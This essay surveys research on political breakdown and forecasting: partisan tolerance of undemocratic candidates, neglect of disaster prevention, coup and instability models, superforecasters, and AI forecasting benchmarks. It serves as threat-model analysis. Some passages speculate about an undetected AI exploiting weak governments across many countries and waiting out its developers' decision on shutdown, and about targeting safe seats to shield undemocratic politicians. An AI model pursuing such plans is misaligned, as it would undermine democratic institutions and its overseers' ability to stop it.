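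In August and September 2018, 1,691 people in a nationally representative survey took part in the experiment, and together they made 21,604 choices. Each person saw 16 pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. Every candidate had an age, sex, race, profession, party and two policy positions, and Graham and Svolik assigned all these at random. In seven of the pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position. For example, he might say that a governor of his own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed, or should prosecute journalists. In four other pairs, both candidates had only harmless entries, such as having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule. (The remaining pairs served as extensions and checks.)

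Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two kinds of pair shows what the undemocratic position cost a candidate. On average his share of the vote fell from 50.0% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. Several further results make this look less reassuring:

- In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither was undemocratic, and 54.8% still did so when their own candidate was. Only about 13% of the party's supporters deserted it.
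- When Graham and Svolik kept only the contests that resembled real elections, in which the Republican is to the right of the Democrat on both issues, the penalty shrank to 3.5 points.
- Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or a conviction for underpaying taxes than for undermining democracy.

The vast majority of the same people had recognised the positions as undemocratic when they rated them one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain these results.

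Graham and Svolik's preferred explanation is polarisation, and they show how it works with a simple model. A candidate is worth −α(x − y)² − δM to a voter, where x is the voter's place on a left-right scale, y is the candidate's, and M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not. The weights α and δ express how much the voter cares about policy and about democracy. In their illustration, α is 8, δ is 2, and the candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2. Everyone between about −0.31 and 0.31 then votes for the more democratic candidate, whichever side that candidate is on. If the candidates move out to −0.4 and 0.4, this middle group shrinks to the people between about −0.16 and 0.16. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but those who would have to cross to the other side to defend it now give up twice as much on policy.

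Imaginary elections are a weak guide to real ones, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 special election in Montana. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who asked him about health care. Most voters had already returned their ballots by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. In 87 precincts, the assault reduced Gianforte's support among election-day voters by about 3.6 points. He lost support in moderate precincts, while voters in heavily Republican ones largely overlooked the assault. He still won the election by six points. Some voters may have seen the assault as bad temper rather than an attack on the free press, but the pattern matches the experiment.

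Voters do sometimes punish their own side. In March 2019 the opposition won the mayor's office in Istanbul by fewer than 14,000 votes, and Turkey's election board annulled the result. In the June rerun, the opposition won by about 800,000 votes. The ruling party's candidate received over 200,000 fewer votes than in March, a loss of about 5%. Some politicians also oppose their own side. In South Korea in December 2024, members of the president's own party helped vote down his declaration of martial law.

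The Istanbul figure isn't much larger than the 3.5 points in the experiment, and it was enough because the first vote had been so close. A penalty this small can change the result only in a close race. Graham and Svolik calculate that only about 5% of US House districts had a margin narrow enough for a realistic penalty to unseat the winner in 2016, and about 15% did in 2018. Someone who wanted to help a politician get away with undemocratic acts could therefore start with the safe seats, which can be identified without AI.

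### Prevention that earns no votes

Voters can also encourage neglect without being loyal to anyone. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on disaster preparedness. The paper estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in damage.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the return on disaster preparedness by comparing spending in US counties with the damage they suffered later. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. That extra 1% cost about $6.7 million nationally. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the spending prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent, within a single term. Flood barriers and similar projects last longer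 than one term, and their later benefits, after allowing for interest and wear, bring the total to about $15 per dollar.

These figures are uncertain. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-term return on each dollar spent on preparedness. The estimate is also an average, so if the government has already built the most useful flood barriers, the next one will achieve less. Still, even the bottom of the range is more than the dollar spent, and the federal government was spending very little on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

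Healy and Malhotra then compared relief and preparedness spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

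In the paper's tests, the clearest difference was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but gave no measurable reward for collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris. Perhaps people notice a cheque more than a public service, whether it comes before a disaster or after. The tests give less support to the explanation in the paper's title, that voters are short-sighted. If voters simply forgot old spending, they should have rewarded money spent in the year before an election much more than money spent earlier, and they didn't. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, so the problem can't just be that a later president gets the credit.

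Later studies disagree about what voters want. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino's finding that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they haven't experienced a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings may be compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because a voter can favour flood barriers in principle and still vote on other grounds. But the remedies differ, since a government could provide information if voters lack it, while a good opinion poll might be enough if legislators misjudge voters.

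Some countries have invested heavily in prevention anyway. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch spent decades building the dams and storm barriers of the Delta Works. Dutch law also sets safety standards for flood defences, so their maintenance depends less on whether voters reward it in a particular year. But it took a catastrophe to start the Delta Works, which is consistent with a general neglect of prevention.

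A government preparing for dangerous AI could have the same difficulty, since voters have little to reward when a disaster doesn't happen. This extrapolates from floods and hurricanes, which voters have seen before.

### Why a tendency is not a date

Even excellent evidence that officers tend to join the side they expect to win can leave it unclear whether the army will abandon a particular president before June. Suppose someone discovers that a country's coup risk is 20% a year instead of the usual 2%. This is valuable knowledge, and statistical models of instability are designed to provide something like it. But if the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a coup on any given day is still only about 1 in 1,600.

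Each mechanism leaves open the facts that would narrow this down:

| Mechanism | Failure to expect | What a dated prediction would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Large groups don't defend a shared interest | When an issue will start to arouse duty or anger |
| Divide and rule | Groups that could remove a ruler don't unite | When his money will run out, or the groups will start to trust each other |
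| Coups as coordination | Officers abandon the side that seems to be losing | Who will move, on what day, and whom the other officers will believe |
| Partisan tolerance | Most supporters forgive their own side | When a leader will overstep, and how close the next election will be |
| Neglect of prevention | Governments prepare too little | When the disaster will strike |

Some of the missing facts lie outside politics, such as the date of a hurricane. Others are decisions that people conceal. The economist Francesco Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. A plotter who values success as much as he fears failure will move when his chances reach 50%. That may happen next week if the government is fragile, or in ten years if it is solid, but about half of such attempts will succeed in either case. Capozza thinks this is why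 the success rate of coups stays near one-half. If so, a forecaster can use that rate to infer the plotters' appetite for risk, but not to predict which government will face the next attempt.

Knowing every officer's grievances might not be enough to predict a coup. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, a theoretical paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models an army whose officers want to rebel only if others do. Once a government has survived an early test, the officers may never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to stay loyal. But the model has other equilibria, in which different expectations also sustain themselves. An analyst would therefore also need to find out which expectations the officers held.

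The mechanisms can also have opposite effects. When a government arrests an opposition leader, Graham and Svolik's results suggest that most of its supporters will tolerate the arrest, and Olson's argument suggests that most of its opponents will stay at home. But a few protesters may start a threshold cascade, in which each person joins once enough others have, and crowds may fill the streets within a week. All three ideas are well established, but none includes a rule for predicting which will prevail in a given city in a given month.

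In at least one of the five cases, the general tendency is a better guide to where failure is likely than to when. Graham and Svolik's findings indicate that voters are least able to punish undemocratic behaviour in safe seats, and anyone can look up which seats are safe.

Predicting that a political failure will happen, without knowing when, is useful only for some plans. A party that expects its rivals to split eventually can prepare an offer to the losing faction and wait, and an AI that nobody suspects could do the same with many governments at once. Waiting is much less useful to an AI whose developers will decide in a few days whether to shut it down, because they would have to quarrel before then.

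## How well could political breakdown be forecast before AI?

Long before language models entered forecasting tournaments, psychologists measured how well people forecast political events, and political scientists built statistical models to predict which countries would break down. An AI system would have to outperform those forecasters and models to show unusual political foresight.

### Experts against simple rules

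The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of expert political forecasts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a typical question, in which the expert divided ten points among the possibilities that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. The project took almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait to see what happened.

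He scored the experts on *calibration* and *discrimination*. A forecaster has good calibration if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that about 70% of the events she rates at 70% occur. She has good discrimination if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

The experts in Tetlock's study did badly, though some retellings make them look worse than they were. Daniel Kokotajlo writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) that many of them did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give a milder summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They say that the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and that specialists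 struggled to outdo experts from other fields. The study does not justify some readers' conclusion that the experts were no better than "dart-tossing chimps".

Even the mild version suggests that hiring experts on a country may be little help in exploiting its politics, because on many questions a well-read outsider with a table of base rates might have forecast about as accurately.

### Superforecasters

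A later project found some people who were clearly better at forecasting than others. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research branch of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made on 199 questions in the first two years. One question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers as news arrived.

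The volunteers' average Brier score was 0.30, while someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. These figures are on the doubled scale, so on a yes-or-no question 0.30 equals an ordinary Brier score of 0.15. A forecaster who always says 82% and is right 82% of the time would score about 0.15.

Differences in accuracy between forecasters persisted. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the gap between the two groups remained large for the rest of the two years. The project also moved its top 2% into elite teams each year and called them superforecasters. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

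More intelligent forecasters were more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.22, compared with 0.30 for working in a team. The volunteers were already well above average in intelligence, and a narrow range of ability hides part of its effect, so the low correlation doesn't show that a far more intelligent forecaster would gain little. Still, some of the skill seems to come from how people work. The best forecasters updated their forecasts often, and those in teams shared articles and criticised each other's reasons.

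Combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy further. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Tetlock has also claimed that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30%. If so, the classified information helped those analysts less than one might expect.

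These numbers come from a favourable set of questions. Kokotajlo points out that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That would have excluded most questions about coups, or about civil war next year in a country that looks calm. The averages also include the last days before each deadline, when the answer was often obvious. The tournament showed that some people can forecast the next few months of a visible crisis quite well, but it was a much weaker test of whether they can see a crisis coming.

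### How accuracy falls with time

Forecasts were less accurate for more distant events, but skill partly made up for this. Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* reports that, on the questions studied, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

For longer periods there is only a small study, but an interesting one. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked some of his participants about changes that happen slowly. They estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last answers came due in 2022, when Tetlock and colleagues scored them on the 0-to-1 scale:

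| Subject | Specialists | Others | Someone who always gave the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Nobody could have known the true base rates in advance, so beating them is impressive. But the specialists had an advantage only on nuclear weapons. On border changes and secessions, which are much closer to political breakdown, the people who had written about such conflicts did no better than the rest. Their errors also grew two and a half times as fast with each additional year.

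Some of that growth reflects harder questions more than fading skill. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in five years, so anyone who answers "no" to everything will score well. More do so in 25 years, which makes the outcomes harder to predict even for someone who knows the base rate. The nuclear specialists did best relative to the base rate over the longer periods.

The evidence is thin, however. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting. They think it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead. A plan that depends on who holds an office needs this kind of forecast, and whether any intelligence could make one is a separate question.

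### Four variables and a two-year lead

Statistical models can cover every country every year, including countries that no one is worried about. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) aimed to predict the start of civil wars, sudden collapses of democracy or central authority, and campaigns of mass killing by governments. It counted 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, with one beginning in about 1.9% of country-years.

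To find out what distinguished these countries, they took 117 of the episodes and compared each with three stable countries from the same region. They used data from two years before the trouble started. After testing a large number of variables they kept four:

- *Type of government*, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy.
- *Infant mortality*, compared with the world average.
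- *Conflict nearby*, meaning armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries.
- *Discrimination* by the state against a minority.

The type of government was the strongest predictor of instability. The riskiest category was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders win office in competitive elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. The paper's examples include Thailand before its 2006 coup. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times higher in these countries than in full autocracies, with a 95% range of about 14 to 101.

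The model correctly classified about 80% of the countries that broke down and a similar share of those that didn't. With data from four years before, it was still right 75% of the time. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a much more complicated model, but the neural networks they tried did not do substantially better. They had only 117 episodes to learn from, which may have been too few for a more powerful method to find additional patterns.

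### Why most alarms are false

Because political breakdown is rare, even a model with 80% accuracy can give mostly false alarms. Suppose breakdown begins in 1% of country-years, or 10 out of 1,000. A model that catches 80% of these onsets gives 8 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 990 country-years, it gives 198 false alarms. Only 8 of its 206 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

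Goldstone and colleagues' own test produced much the same pattern. They tested how well an analyst could have forecast the period from 1995 to 2004 by using the model each year, with its weights set using only earlier data. They flagged the riskiest fifth of countries.

| | Invented example | Test on 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 1,000 | 1,246 |
| Onsets | 10 | 21 |
| Onsets flagged in advance | 8 | 18 |
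| Quiet country-years flagged | 198 | 233 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Risk in a country-year without an alarm | 0.25% | 0.3% |

Always predicting no onset would have been correct in 98.3% of these country-years, compared with 81% for the model, but would have missed all 21 onsets.

Flagging only the riskiest tenth of countries helps a little. That group accounted for 14 of the 21 onsets, and about 11% of the alarms were right. The paper's much higher figure, that 87% of cases in the highest-risk tenth went on to break down, comes from a matched comparison in which Goldstone and colleagues deliberately made every fourth case a breakdown. In the real world fewer than one in fifty were, so the same warning is much less likely to be right.

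Because breakdowns are rare, most of a model's alarms will be false unless it very rarely flags quiet years. Suppose breakdowns start in 1% of country-years and a model catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 20% of quiet years, only about 4% of its alarms will be right. For half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of quiet years.

### A model that aged

The test on 1995–2004 was also easier than a real forecast would have been. Goldstone and colleagues set the weights using only earlier data, but they had already chosen the four variables by studying the years up to 2003.

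Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later tested the model on other periods. They found that its predictive power peaked in the decade of the original test and was relatively poor in more recent years. They conclude that the decline isn't fully explained by the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010 and struck autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe. They found similar problems with attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and infer that the causes of instability change over time.

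This is a serious problem for anyone planning years ahead. Users learn that such a model has stopped working only after it has missed several breakdowns. Only about two breakdowns happen each year, so this takes a while, and more computing power won't make it faster.

### Old wars and new ones

Some conflict forecasts look much more accurate than this because they include wars already under way. Suppose 10 of 100 countries are at war, and over the next year one war ends and a new one starts elsewhere. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 98 countries but will miss the new war, which would have been the most useful thing to predict.

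The political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann drew attention to the difference between forecasting continuing wars and new ones in a 2017 essay in *Science*, where they asked whether it was time to adjust expectations of conflict prediction. A continuing war is easier to forecast because there are already armies in the field and a record of where they fought last month. A new war may begin with a decision that a few people are keeping secret, in a country with no recent fighting to learn from. The task force's model is used only for the harder problem of forecasting new episodes, since it leaves out countries where one is already in progress.

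The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, covers both. It publishes monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. In 2021 its team reviewed the forecasts it had published for July 2018 to December 2019 and reported that they had performed well compared with earlier tests. For 2020 to 2022, it forecast almost constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was correct but would have surprised few people who followed those countries. The team also saw some signs of falling risk in Mozambique, but insurgents there captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia in August 2020 and held it for a year. One miss doesn't discredit a probabilistic system, but this one shows that escalation is hard to forecast.

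ViEWS has since turned to forecasting the number of deaths. For a competition that began in 2023, its team asked entrants to assign probabilities to a range of possible death tolls, because a single average would not show a small chance of a very bloody war.

### What a list of weak points is worth

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the user does in response. A government that evacuated its embassy after every alarm would do so needlessly more than nine times out of ten, and would soon start ignoring the alarms. Someone who only wants to know which countries to watch can tolerate far more errors.

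In the 1995–2004 test, the model in effect produced a list of about 25 countries a year, and 18 of the 21 breakdowns happened in countries on the list. Suppose preparing to benefit from a breakdown costs an actor $1 million per country per year, perhaps to pay analysts and keep up contacts. Preparing in every country would cost about $59 million for each breakdown the actor was ready for. Limiting preparation to the listed countries would reduce that to about $14 million, but the actor would miss three breakdowns in ten years. An aid agency deciding where to store food could make the same calculation.

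The list is more valuable to someone who can wait. An annual risk of 11% adds up to about 45% over five years and 70% over ten, if it stays constant. Goldstone and colleagues reached similar figures by tracking what happened to countries after they entered the riskiest tenth.

Such a list helps with the first of the five steps, finding a weakness, and a little with the second. It isn't a causal forecast, because the high risk in factional countries doesn't show that making a country more factional would bring it down. Goldstone and colleagues published their method and data, so a threatened government can read them too.

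The countries on the list are also mostly poor, with half-democratic governments. The paper classes China as a full autocracy and the United States, like all the rich OECD democracies at the time, as a full democracy. The two countries whose decisions about advanced AI matter most are therefore in the model's two safest categories.

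## How well do AI systems forecast politics now?

The task force's model uses only four facts about each country, so it can't account for a coalition partner who walked out of a cabinet meeting last night. A forecasting system that uses language models can find a news report of the walkout and change its estimate within minutes. In 2024 such systems were clearly less accurate than superforecasters. By the summer of 2026 the best were about as accurate as superforecasters on the main public test, although many of the test's questions have little to do with politics.

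### From a question to a probability

Suppose someone asks whether a prime minister will still be in office at the end of March. A language model could answer at once from what it learned in training, but its information might be months old. The leading systems therefore do research first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how the system of a company called Cassi AI works. For the prime minister, the stages might look like this:

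1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, such as when the next budget vote is and how large the government's majority is, and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current news and data, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models read the material, and each gives a probability, say 10%, 12% and 30%.
4. Another model examines their reasoning. If the 30% depends on a rumour that the party has since denied, the final forecast might be 12%.

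Combining forecasts from several models helps because their mistakes partly cancel out, as people's mistakes did in the Good Judgment Project. It helps much less if the models all rely on the same false report. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

Developers can also make a system forecast the same event again with no memory of the answer, which no human can do. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasting startups give their systems snapshots of old news, ask about events that have since happened, and check which instructions would have produced better forecasts.

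Such tests are easy to spoil. A model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search may return an old article that an editor later updated. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research that found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. A system with this kind of leak will seem much better at forecasting last year's elections than next year's. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, outcomes can't leak into ForecastBench through training because it uses this method.

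### Level with the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two types of question. A program generates *dataset questions* from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. *Market questions* come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability.

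The institute reports scores on a "Brier Index", where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question scores 50. In spring 2026 superforecasters still led the closest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the institute announced that several systems had probably matched them overall, and that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, while machines have an obvious advantage at looking up data.

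The results are compatible with AI systems and superforecasters being equally accurate, but they don't establish it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values are 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. By August only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these made up half of the superforecasters' overall score. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than AI superiority.

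The human forecasts are also old. ForecastBench still compares new systems with answers that 39 superforecasters gave once, in July 2024. The systems of 2026 face different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects strongly to the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Both habits were associated with better accuracy in the tournament that Tetlock and Mellers's team won. The company also complains that some "market" questions need little judgement about world affairs, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

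Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but the institute accepts that the baseline is out of date and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, claims of parity rest on a comparison with 39 people who were working mostly alone two years earlier.

### Beating the price

A party strategist who wants to know whether a prominent government will fall can often look up the price on a prediction market for free. AI gives her an advantage over other strategists only if its forecasts are more accurate than that price or cover questions that no market does.

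ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so their scores can be compared with the score from copying that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant who submitted this price in August would have scored 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying would have. ForecastBench also runs simple models without the tools that competitors use. These typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

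(The superforecasters' score had been 80.3 in April. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but newer questions had made the whole pool harder, which lowered everyone's index. The human and AI scores are comparable only on the same date.)

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters one by one. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because, with enough forecasters, some will seem to beat the market by luck. About 90 might have been no better or worse than the market. Without the correction, two forecasters, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, beat the market at the usual significance threshold, which is about as many as luck alone would produce among those 90.

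Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had named them before the analysis. Without it, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. This seems right for the superforecasters, who earned the title years earlier. It is less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for doing well on what must be largely the same questions.

The test was also slightly harder than beating the price that entrants saw, because ForecastBench scores them against the price on the day their forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little room to improve on the market. A fair reading is that the best systems may beat the market slightly and that most entrants clearly don't.

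Some AI systems may be doing little more than adjusting market prices. Good Judgment reports that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. In one explanation, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

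But much of politics has no prediction market. Few people trade contracts on whether the fourth-largest party in a provincial assembly will change its leader, and superforecasters are too expensive to ask about every such party. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a startup, needs ten minutes and a few dollars. At $5 each, $10,000 would buy 2,000 FutureSearch forecasts. Forecasts this cheap could greatly help with finding a weakness, the first of the five steps. But ForecastBench can't show how accurate they would be, because the system would have less news to read about each party and no market price to start from.

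### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, holds a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much oil would cost. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest, which suits bots because they can check the news at any hour.

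The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. Luck plays some part in any single tournament, but Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs. If good forecasting costs this little, small political parties and the newspapers that investigate them can afford it.

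The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants may not be the world's best, and that the cup covers only four months. Metaculus also employs professional forecasters, and Good Judgment notes that they beat the bots by a large margin in every quarterly comparison from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Those comparisons predate the current systems. In May 2026, general models were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus community's combined forecast but were still far behind the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That comparison leaves out the specialised systems, which are usually better.

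Some developers have bet money on their systems' forecasts. FutureSearch, which came fifth in the cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of the developers of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user of such a system would earn. Still, these profits are some evidence that AI can help people to beat markets. They are compatible with Dominus's findings, because a bettor can skip every question on which the market seems right, while a ForecastBench entrant is scored on all of them. Someone looking for a government to exploit could also be selective, and ignore those where they see no opportunity.

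### Forecasting a war as it unfolds

In March 2026, Li, Li and Zhou asked five language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, about the war that the United States and Israel had just begun against Iran. The war started after the models were trained, so their training data could not have included the outcomes.

Li and colleagues chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March. For each moment, they gave the models earlier news articles and asked three to five questions, 42 in all, such as whether Iran might disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and whether Britain was likely to join the war. Each model's score was 1 minus the average gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, so always answering 50% would score 0.50.

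| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Escalation to new weapons, targets and countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

The models scored highest, at 0.85, on questions posed after Qatar stopped producing liquefied gas, such as whether gas prices would rise. They scored lowest, averaging 0.55, on questions posed after Israel had invaded Lebanon and nine countries were involved in the war. All five gave a very high probability that the war would spread further. Claude scored 0.35, well below the score for always answering 50%.

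Economic effects are easier to predict than political decisions because it is well understood how shortages raise prices. Whether Iran's new leader would negotiate depended on a few people who were under attack and had reasons to hide their intentions. The models also weighted political signals differently. Gemini gave Britain a fairly high chance of joining the war, partly because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. Claude and GPT gave more weight to the absence of British warships from the Gulf.

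Some of the models' answers were inconsistent. On the eve of the war, the models correctly assessed that American strikes were imminent. But when Li and colleagues then asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy to strikes, GPT and Gemini rated that fairly likely too, because mediators had reported progress in the talks. A planner relying on those two models could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which question they asked first.

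This study is better evidence of where the models are weak than of how well they forecast. Li and colleagues did not put the same questions to human forecasters. Their score also rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. If an event has a 70% chance, a model that forecasts 70% will average 0.58, while one that forecasts 100% will average 0.70. They chose the 11 moments already knowing that these had mattered, and they scored a question as "no" if the event hadn't happened by the time of writing, which for some questions was little more than a week later. They ask readers to treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning.

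### American democracy in an election year

Many political scientists now worry about the United States, which the task force's model classed among the safest countries. Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026. Its report, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), compares their forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Because political scientists have been too pessimistic in the past, Bright Line Watch lowers their probabilities to match their record.

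One question was whether two or more candidates who lost competitive races for governor or senator in the midterm elections on 3 November would refuse to concede. The humans thought this less likely than the AI systems did. The table shows each forecast and the Brier score it would get under either answer.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if fewer than two refused | Score if two or more refused |
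|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists (adjusted) | 14% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Metaculus community | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Preseen | 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| FutureSearch | 37% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Mantic | 42% | 0.18 | 0.34 |

News reports from the weeks after the vote suggest that the answer is "fewer than two", but they don't quite settle it. The Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that losing Republican candidates quickly accepted their defeats. *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Sullivan, who lost his Senate seat, accepted the result after three weeks, the day after the state certified it.

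Two other cases are less clear. In Alabama, the Democrat Doug Jones would not concede the governor's race on election night (Everett, 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*), but that race may not count as competitive. In Kansas, the Republican Ty Masterson trailed by 5,557 votes and wanted "another look" at the count, as KSAL's *Masterson Calls For “Another Look”* (2026) reported the next day. Waiting for a recount isn't the same as refusing to concede. Still, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quotes a New York Times article suggesting that losers may now fail to concede more often than ever.

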